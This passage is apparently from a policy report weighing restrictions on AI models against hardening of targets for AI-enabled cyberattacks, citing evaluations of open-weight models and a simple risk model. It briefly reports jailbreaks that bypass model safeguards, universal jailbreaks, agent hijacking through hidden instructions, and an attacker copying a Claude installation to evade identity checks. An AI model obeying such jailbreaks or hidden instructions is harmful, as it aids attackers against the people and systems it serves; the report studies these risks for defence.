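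Attackers may not even need to fine-tune. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have had similar experiences with other open-weight models. For example, when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked again a few times.

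The safeguards on closed models have gaps too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with many kinds of forbidden request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But xAI and Google can close such a gap for all their users at once, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. If Z.ai publishes a safer version of its model, attackers can keep using the old one.

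### The lag in July 2026

AISI published its first measurement of the delay in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two releases.

The main test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

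AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies count to measure and bill usage.

| Test | Open model | Closest closed model | Lag | Cost, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
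| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 per task |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 per task |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 and $85 per attempt |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | $1.19 per attempt |

AISI now puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best even when it came out.

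The lower prices benefit criminals too. In the earlier clinic example, an attempt brought in $100 on average. If it used as much computing as one attempt at The Last Ones, the attacker's profit would be $15 with Opus and $54 with GLM-5.2, provided both succeeded equally often. AISI based its costs on the developers' advertised prices, but an attacker who runs the model privately pays for hardware and electricity instead.

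The simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-defended company because nobody was monitoring them, they had no security software, and the attacker started inside. AISI had only a few such networks, so it trusts the results from the short tasks more. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its estimate of the lag is probably slightly too long.

The study's biggest limitation is that it only shows open models catching up with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would make similar jumps.

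### Catching up with Mythos Preview

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), soon tested a stronger open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so on this network Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

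Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. It did much worse at writing code to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a part of Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models ran their own code, the most serious outcome, using 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

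The gap in exploit writing seems to have narrowed within weeks. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and came just behind them at exploiting flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

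Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, strong at building complete exploits, and write that the models Anthropic warned about "have now arrived". If so, open models caught up in under five months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to need another six to twelve months.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag. It uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI and puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at the other skills in the index. Calling the model equal to Mythos would then be an overstatement, but software makers should still worry about it.

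So far, the release doesn't seem to have caused a disaster. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed since Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of critical flaws then became public, including some in PHP and the programming platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it.

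Two months is a short time to judge by. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, although a criminal would still have to get people to visit. The calm also doesn't show that a leak in April would have been harmless, because by the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws for almost five months.

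### Is restriction a lost cause?

Uren argued in June that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle". Uren's main example is a man who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude and Codex. Uren thought the man could by then have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own machine, because routine hacking no longer requires the best models. Uren therefore wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, by putting less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and company systems.

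Uren doesn't cite a test of Qwen 3.6 on such attacks, and this attacker relied heavily on the model's ability, giving Claude vague instructions and leaving it to work out most of the rest. Uren also accepts that open models couldn't yet run fully automated campaigns and were mainly speeding up experts' work. But Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack a month later, so the argument was at most slightly premature.

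It may be longer before desktop computers can run these models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, far more than a desktop computer has. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would need about 160 gigabytes, which an expensive workstation can hold. Criminals can also rent or hijack servers.

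The security researcher Joshua Saxe agrees with Uren that restriction will fail in the end. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) wants defenders to get the best models quickly and use them to fix basic weaknesses, such as logins without two-factor authentication, outdated software and administrator pages that anyone on the internet can reach. Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them. But most of the activity in the attackers' chat logs that Cisco studied was on closed models. Many criminals apparently haven't switched to open models, so controls on closed models can still catch them.

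An item in Uren's newsletter about police operations against criminal networks also contains a good argument for temporary restrictions. SystemBC and DanaBot, two pieces of malware that police disrupted, were back within three and six months, respectively. Uren still thinks such operations are worthwhile because criminals have to spend time and effort rebuilding their tools, and compares the work to mowing a lawn. A restriction that holds for four to seven months could be worthwhile for the same reason, provided it doesn't hinder defenders too much.

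New abilities also keep appearing, and each one gives defenders another chance to prepare. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open ones.

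That advantage is most useful to organisations, such as browser makers, that have already fixed the flaws that weaker models can find. A new restriction would hardly have helped the hypothetical school, which hadn't installed an existing patch.

### What defenders can finish in time

Some hardening can be finished well before open models catch up. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws that Mythos found, and the median organisation fully fixes a flaw from CISA's catalog in 43 days. Together these steps take about two months, so many users would be safe before an open model could find the same flaw.

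But half of organisations are slower than the median, and flaws outside the catalog are less urgent. In Bitsight's scans from 2023, organisations took about 175 days to fix half of the catalog flaws visible from the internet, which is nearly all of a six-month lag. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, so for most of these flaws the adaptation buffer ran out before a patch was available.

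Public programmes take longer. The FCC took 18 months to go from adopting its school security pilot to making its first funding decisions, and the main duties in Europe's device law will take three years to come into effect. If open models take five months to catch up with the best closed models each time, they could do so about seven times in three years. A restriction that lasts a few months is too short to cover this kind of work, so governments have to start the work well before they know which AI ability they are preparing for.

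### Defenders who need open models

Open weights also help defenders, especially those who can't send their data to an AI company. AISI lists several advantages of running a model privately:

- no data goes back to the developer
- the user can adapt the model to a particular task
- the only running cost is the computing
- the developer can't change or withdraw the model

Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2, an open model, when hosted models blocked their evidence. An open model would also have kept working through the Fable 5 shutdown.

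A school might also prefer not to send its server logs to an AI company. Few could run a 320-billion-parameter model themselves, but a regional security centre could buy one suitable machine and use it for hundreds of schools. Moonshot also argues that open models let more organisations check old software that gets little attention. That could help the users of obscure programs.

Private hosting also has risks. Saxe worries about models under the indirect control of the Chinese government running commands on servers across democratic countries. A model can also follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a file or web page, an attack known as agent hijacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist this better than other Chinese open models. A centre that uses such a model to read logs should still not give it an administrator password.

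### Delaying or limiting the release of weights

Özcan and colleagues want developers to decide in stages how widely to release a model, and to publish its weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. In July 2025 they found no common standard for this decision, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Anthropic's Amodei suggests testing all powerful models, not only open ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The case for testing before release is strongest for open models, because the developer can't withdraw them if it finds a problem later.

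Some Chinese developers have begun to hold back model weights voluntarily. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and kept the weights private for two weeks. Maintainers take about that long to patch one serious flaw, so users had almost no time to install the patch. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. At the pace seen in Glasswing, waiting for maintainers to patch all of them might have taken years. It would be more practical to wait until the most serious flaws in widely used software are patched, then allow perhaps two months for users to install the patches.

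Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous by removing hacking material from its training data and practice exercises while keeping general programming skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as often. It still did better than its predecessor.

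Filtering seems more durable than refusal training because an attacker has to teach the model missing skills rather than just remove its refusals. But Saxe notes that attackers can fine-tune open models for hacking, and Moonshot's figures don't show how quickly fine-tuning could restore the lost ability. An independent tester could measure this by fine-tuning both versions on the same hacking exercises and comparing how much training each needs to reach 90%.

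Governments have less control over open models than over closed ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious time to act is before publication, but the strongest open models in these tests all come from Chinese companies, and American rules can't easily stop those companies from publishing. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. The draft was still open for comment later that month.

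In Varian's terms, withholding an ability is a weakest-link problem, because it fails if even one developer publishes the ability. An agreement among American companies would therefore barely lengthen the lag unless Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek joined it. Saxe doubts that the United States and China could cooperate closely enough, and wants American companies to publish stronger open models so that fewer organisations depend on Chinese ones. These companies could still filter out hacking material, as Moonshot did, since most organisations want an open model for ordinary work.

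## Where each strategy lowers risk more

Restrictions on particular AI models have lasted weeks or months, while most hardening programmes take years to reach the organisations that need them. Which strategy prevents more harm therefore depends partly on the period considered. It also depends on how many attackers need the restricted model and how many targets the hardening covers, and nobody has measured either well.

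### The eight cases side by side

The table follows the order of the earlier sections, from schools to open-weight models.

| Case | Who pays | Time to effect | Reach | Measured effect | Side effects | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools (FCC pilot) | Public funds | 18 months to the first awards | 26% of applicants | None yet | New tools need staff | Thieves can go through a supplier |
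| Baseline security (Cyber Essentials) | The organisation | Slow spread since 2014 | 1.4% of the smallest firms | 92% fewer insurance claims, partly from selection | Fees and paperwork | Few small firms take part |
| Consumer devices | Manufacturers, then buyers | Years, as old devices wear out | Mostly new devices | None for the laws; quarantine left 18 fewer infected homes per 100 | Higher prices, blocked connections | Old devices stay online |
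| Patching deadlines | Federal agencies | Days to weeks | Federal agencies | 63% more listed flaws fixed on time, partly because agencies are large | Faulty updates | Zero-days have no patch |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, partners, volunteers | Two weeks for an average serious flaw, months for many others | About 200 organisations and their users | 629 of 5,087 reported open-source flaws patched | Overloaded maintainers | Too few people to write patches |
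| AI companies' controls | AI companies, blocked users | Seconds for a filter, weeks for some bans | Users of one company's closed models | 11.4 million bans in six months, attacks prevented unknown | Blocked defenders | Hacking resembles honest work |
| Export order | Anthropic and its customers | Hours | All users of two models | One bypass fixed, attacks prevented unknown | Defenders lost the models too | Other models stayed available |
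| Open-weight models (delayed release) | Developers, users who wait | Immediate | Only developers that agree | None | Defenders wait for a private model | One developer can publish for everyone |

In most of these cases, nobody has measured the effect on successful attacks. The best evidence comes from experiments on hardening, such as the quarantine of infected homes and the Heartbleed warnings, in which researchers decided at random who got help first. Researchers can't randomly assign criminals to a restricted model and count the victims, so the lack of results for account bans and the export order is only weak evidence that restricting AI users doesn't work.

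The strategies differ most in speed. The think tank CSIS, in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, wants every business that uses software to harden its defences, "ideally in the next few months". A large company with security staff may manage that. The record of hardening programmes suggests that small companies won't, unless a supplier does the work for them.

### A simple model

Analysts often treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) applies this approach to AI. Restricting AI users lowers the threat, while hardening targets lowers their vulnerability or the consequences of a successful attack.

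Over a period of *T* months, a restriction prevents this share of the harm:

*a* × *e* × min(*L*, *T*) ÷ *T*

The share of harm from attackers who need the restricted model is *a*. The restriction lasts *L* months and prevents a fraction *e* of that harm during that time. The term min(*L*, *T*) is the smaller of *L* and *T*. Attackers who switch to another model lower *e*.

Hardening prevents

*c* × *h* × (1 − *d*)

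where *c* is the share of harm that falls on the targets it covers, averaged over the period, and *h* is the share of attacks on those targets that now fail. Displacement, *d*, is the share of those failures that attackers make up for by breaking into somebody else.

Suppose 1,000 schools suffer 100 successful attacks a year, or 300 in three years, and all the attacks do equal harm. Half of the attackers need a model that the developer restricts for six months, and the restriction stops 60% of those attackers. In those six months it prevents 15 of 50 attacks, or 30%. Those 15 attacks are only 5% of the three-year total.

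A hardening programme covers 30% of the schools on average and stops half of the attacks on them, but a fifth of the attackers it stops succeed at another school. Over three years, 90 attacks would have hit the covered schools. The programme stops 45 of them, but nine of those attackers succeed elsewhere, so it prevents 36 attacks, or 12% of all attacks. If average coverage is only 5% in the first six months, hardening prevents one attack in that time, or 2% of the attacks in that period.

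The inputs are invented, so it matters which of them could reverse the three-year result. The table changes one at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Restriction prevents more over 36 months if it is |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, harm from attackers who need the model | 50% | No value is high enough |
| *e*, effectiveness of the restriction | 60% | No value is high enough |
| *L*, months it lasts | 6 | Above 14.4 |
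| *c*, coverage of hardening | 30% | Below 12.5% |
| *h*, effectiveness of hardening | 50% | Below 21% |
| *d*, displacement | 20% | Above 67% |

Making the six-month restriction perfect would raise its three-year effect to only 8.3%. Making it last longer would help more, but open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only four to seven months. Over six months, restriction lowers risk more unless hardening covers more than 75% of the harm.

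The 12% figure is also too high for a programme that starts from nothing. If coverage rises steadily from zero to 30% over the three years, it averages 15%, and hardening prevents 6%, only slightly more than the restriction does. Hardening's advantage then comes mainly in later years, provided somebody maintains the protection.

A developer could also restrict each new model. Suppose a better one appears every six months, so that some model is always restricted. If half of the harm always came from attackers who needed the newest model, this policy would prevent 30% of the harm over three years. But criminals only need a model that is good enough for the job, and older models become available to everyone. If the share of harm that depends on the newest model halves with each release, the policy prevents 9.8%. That is nearly double the effect of restricting a single model, but still below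 12%.

### Where displaced attackers go

There is little direct evidence on displacement, and its size probably varies widely. If one school patches its server, an attacker who can scan the internet for unpatched servers will quickly find another. *d* is then close to 100%, and the patch protects that school while doing almost nothing for schools as a group.

In mass attacks, however, displacement can be negative, meaning that hardening some targets also protects the others. The profit inequality in the section on small targets implies that protecting enough schools can make a whole campaign unprofitable if criminals can't tell which ones are hardened.

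The nearest quantitative evidence comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), part of a project led by SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. The paper modeled ransomware attacks on small and large companies. As AI improved in the model, more criminal groups attacked small companies and succeeded more often, while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. For infrastructure sabotage, the number of attackers grew more at large sites. These results compare how much AI helps attackers at different targets, but they don't show where an attacker goes after hardening blocks the first attempt.

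### What published risk models say about the inputs

Murray and colleagues model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They start with figures for a world without useful AI, then estimate how each factor changes as models solve harder hacking tasks.

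Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, which were invented specialists played by an AI model. With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original figures. When human and simulated experts estimated the same scenario, the increase in total harm could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

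Murray and colleagues' model can't show which strategy works better, because it assumes that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. With *e* at 60%, that factor would be 40%, so their model's structure is compatible with the simple model's.

Two other models help to estimate *a*. If AI multiplies the harm by *u*, the share that depends on AI is 1 − 1/*u*, so if AI doubles the harm, half of the new total depends on it.

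*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion to a baseline of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage without AI, so about 12% of the new total would depend on AI. Most of the added damage would come from phishing, payment fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small firms, which weaker models can also assist. Only about $18 billion, or 3% of the total, would depend on the advanced skill of breaking through a large company's network.

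*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers a much narrower threat, worms that destroy or lock data. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. The paper's survey suggests that the risk would rise three- to fivefold if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the powerful code such a worm needs. By the same formula, *a* would then be between 67% and 80%.

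The next table shows the model's results for these shares. As in the example, the restriction lasts six months and is 60% effective.

| Threat | *a* | Prevented over 6 months | Prevented over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented attacks on schools | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Cybercrime with help from any AI (Anterola and colleagues) | 12% | 7% | 1.2% |
| Cybercrime that needs the advanced skill (Anterola and colleagues) | 3% | 2% | 0.3% |
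| Worms that destroy or lock data (Halstead and Righetti) | 67–80% | 40–48% | 7–8% |

For ordinary cybercrime, *a* is probably far below half. If it is 3%, a new restriction prevents no more in its first six months than the hypothetical hardening programme that has reached 5% of schools. For worms, the restriction prevents about 20 times as much as that programme in the same period.

These shares are rough because Anterola and colleagues chose most of their inputs themselves and set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero. They took a 60% success rate against large companies from Mythos Preview's results on an undefended test network, although their own step-by-step calculation gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would cut the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

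The model by Anterola and colleagues also compares ways of releasing an AI. Filters on a public model cut the added harm by 42%, from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion. Trusted access cuts it by more than 99%, to $0.32 billion, while open weights double the original $67.9 billion. The result for trusted access assumes that the least skilled attackers would keep only about one in a thousand of their opportunities. Copying a developer's Claude installation, as one attacker did, is one way around identity checks, and Anterola and colleagues treat the one-in-a-thousand figure as something for auditors to test.

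The same model can be changed slightly to include hardening. If defences halve the added harm from the four simpler kinds of crime, the total falls by $24.8 billion, compared with $28.6 billion for the filters. Both figures are model estimates, not measurements, but they suggest that leaving defence out can make restriction look more necessary than it is.

### Routine crime against schools

For everyday attacks on schools, *a*, the share of harm from attackers who need the restricted model, is probably small. The PowerSchool thief needed only a password, and losing the AI model would probably have delayed the 3AM attacker only by hours. In Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, phishing gained most from the models of late 2025, which would remain available under a restriction on newer models. If *a* is 5%, a six-month restriction prevents 3% of the harm while it lasts and 0.5% of the harm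 over three years.

Hardening like that in the example can lower risk by more than 0.5% with an average coverage of just over 1%. Some real programmes barely reach that coverage, such as Cyber Essentials among the smallest British firms. A supplier can reach a much larger share of targets. For example, over 98% of cPanel servers received an update.

For a school, the method of hardening may matter more than the choice between hardening and restriction. A voluntary hardening scheme that few schools join can lower risk as little as a short restriction on a model that few criminals need.

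Restricting AI users would matter more if many unskilled criminals came to rely on AI agents to carry out whole attacks, as in the Jadepuffer case, and if no open-weight model could do the same work.

### A sudden supply of zero-days

When AI suddenly finds many new flaws, no patches exist yet, so *h* starts low. This is the strongest case for restriction in computer security, especially when one flaw affects millions of machines.

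Halstead and Righetti call the necessary tools "elite exploits". These attack software on more than 10 million systems, need no click from the victim, and let an outsider run code with an administrator's powers. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked some that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. They think the worst versions could have cost around $100 billion, partly because an accidental off switch halted WannaCry after seven hours.

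Hardening has helped against cyberattacks by individuals before. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the major recent attacks. However, AI could give individuals that ability again before defenders can respond.

The survey by Halstead and Righetti directly compares keeping a model closed, with safeguards, to giving vetted defenders the unrestricted model for four months and then publishing its weights. The median respondent expected both policies to lower the risk compared with publishing the weights immediately, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some thought safeguards would mostly stop less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months was enough. Only 17 to 21 people answered in each round, all before Anthropic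 announced Mythos, so the survey gives no firm ranking of the two policies.

The simple model can also mislead in this case because it counts every month of delay as a month of harm prevented. That assumption fits thefts that occur throughout the year, but a restriction may only postpone a worm that somebody will release as soon as they have the tools. Suppose the worm would cause $10 billion in damage today, and the damage is proportional to the number of unpatched machines. If owners patch 80% of the machines during a six-month restriction, the later attack causes $2 billion in damage. If they patch none, it still causes $10 billion.

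*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) analyses this race mathematically, treating flaws as a queue waiting for patches. Over an endless future, the expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. This result doesn't forecast the number of attacks next year, but it does show why finding flaws faster isn't enough if patching grows too slowly.

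Project Glasswing has this problem, since its queue of reported but unpatched open-source flaws grew by about 127 a week between May and November. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) represents AI as a multiplier on the rates at which flaws appear, attackers exploit them and defenders patch them. If AI doubled the rates of both reporting and patching, Glasswing's queue would grow by about 254 a week. For the queue to stop growing, patching would have to speed up by more than discovery does.

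### Rare attacks with mass casualties

An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects cyberattacks by AI agents to be big but "likely recoverable if we prepare". A school can restore its files from a backup, although it can't make leaked medical records private again. Deaths from a chemical or biological attack can't be reversed.

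In a 2021 example cited by Anderljung and Hazell, two researchers changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, on a six-year-old laptop, the model had listed more than 40,000, including some it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. It is hardly possible to protect every place where somebody could release a poison, and punishment comes after people have died. Anderljung and Hazell therefore want developers to offer such models only through their own services and to approve access for researchers who work on countermeasures.

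In the simple model, *h* may be very low once such an attack is under way. If hardening stopped 5% of the harm at protected targets instead of 50%, the programme from the example would prevent 1.2% over three years, compared with 5% for the restriction. Vaccines and early detection of disease can raise *h*, but a new agent may spread before they are ready.

Attackers also face early barriers other than restrictions on AI. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and argue that general-purpose AI helps most where the attacker lacks information. Other stages require materials, laboratory skill or a way past official checks. If those stages remain very difficult, even much better information may hardly raise the overall chance of success. But attackers can sometimes get around a physical barrier, so multiplying the chances of success at each stage of a single route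 can understate the risk. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to quantify it.

Anderljung and Hazell think controls on the physical means of an attack probably matter even more than controls on the AI. A company that makes molecules to order can check what a customer wants and refuse the order. This also works against an attacker who has an open-weight model.

The argument for restriction therefore applies to computer security only where an attack would be similarly irreversible. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, summarizing Matthew van der Merwe's research, puts a catastrophic attack on the American power grid at about 100 million people without electricity for a week. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Such an attack might justify a restriction that would be excessive for school ransomware, but nobody can estimate its probability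 from past cases.

### What is known about costs

GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates the damage at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues start from this figure. About $200 billion is direct losses to individuals, another $200 billion is losses and response costs at businesses, and the remaining $100 billion is additional spending on defence. These figures estimate total damage and don't show how much either strategy would save.

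Some hardening programmes do cost money. The average award in the second round of the FCC's school pilot was $190,948. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that an attack costs a school $400,000 and its families another $1.2 million. The awards would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack for every eight recipients. If only the school's own loss is counted, they would have to prevent one for every two recipients.

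No comparable figure exists for restricting AI users. AI companies know what they spend on filters and reviewers, but the larger loss may be the legitimate work that users abandon after a refusal. Until somebody measures that loss, a claim that either strategy is cheaper has little support.

Counting losses in dollars also favours large victims. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid hackers $19 million in 2026. That was about 41 times the average ransom demand in education the year before. A government that counted only ransoms would protect one such firm before 40 schools. It would miss most of the loss to pupils, who can't pay a ransom and may be affected by the leak of their data for decades.

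### When the strategies help or hinder each other

If the two strategies work independently, their effects almost add up. In the three-year example, restriction leaves 95% of the harm and hardening leaves 88% of that, so together they prevent 16.4%. This is slightly less than the 17% total of their separate effects because either strategy alone would have stopped some of the same attacks.

The two strategies together can lower risk further if defenders use the time the restriction gives them. Suppose the six-month restriction gives hosting companies and software makers a head start that raises average coverage from 30% to 35%. Hardening then prevents 14% instead of 12%. The extra two percentage points are almost half of the restriction's own effect, and they can last after the restriction ends.

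Hardening can also make restrictions work better. Strong logins protect the verified accounts in trusted access programmes, and cleaning up home routers removes a hiding place for banned users. Bernardi and colleagues add that a society that can handle a capability has less need to restrict it, so researchers and businesses can use it more freely. A well-protected school system would therefore weaken the case for filters that refuse a technician's questions.

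The strategies conflict when a restriction takes tools away from defenders. Safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators during an incident, and the export order cut Mythos users off for two weeks or more. In the three-year example, a restriction that reduced average hardening coverage from 30% to 17.5% would cancel its own benefit. Losing one model for eighteen days could hardly reduce coverage that much, but a lasting rule that kept capable models from small security firms might, particularly if those firms patch systems for schools and clinics.

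Hardening can also help attackers, because they can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. This is a reason to decide when to lift a restriction by how many users have installed the fix. If a developer publishes a model's weights on the day the patches come out, organisations that update slowly will face attackers who know about the flaw and have a model that can exploit it.
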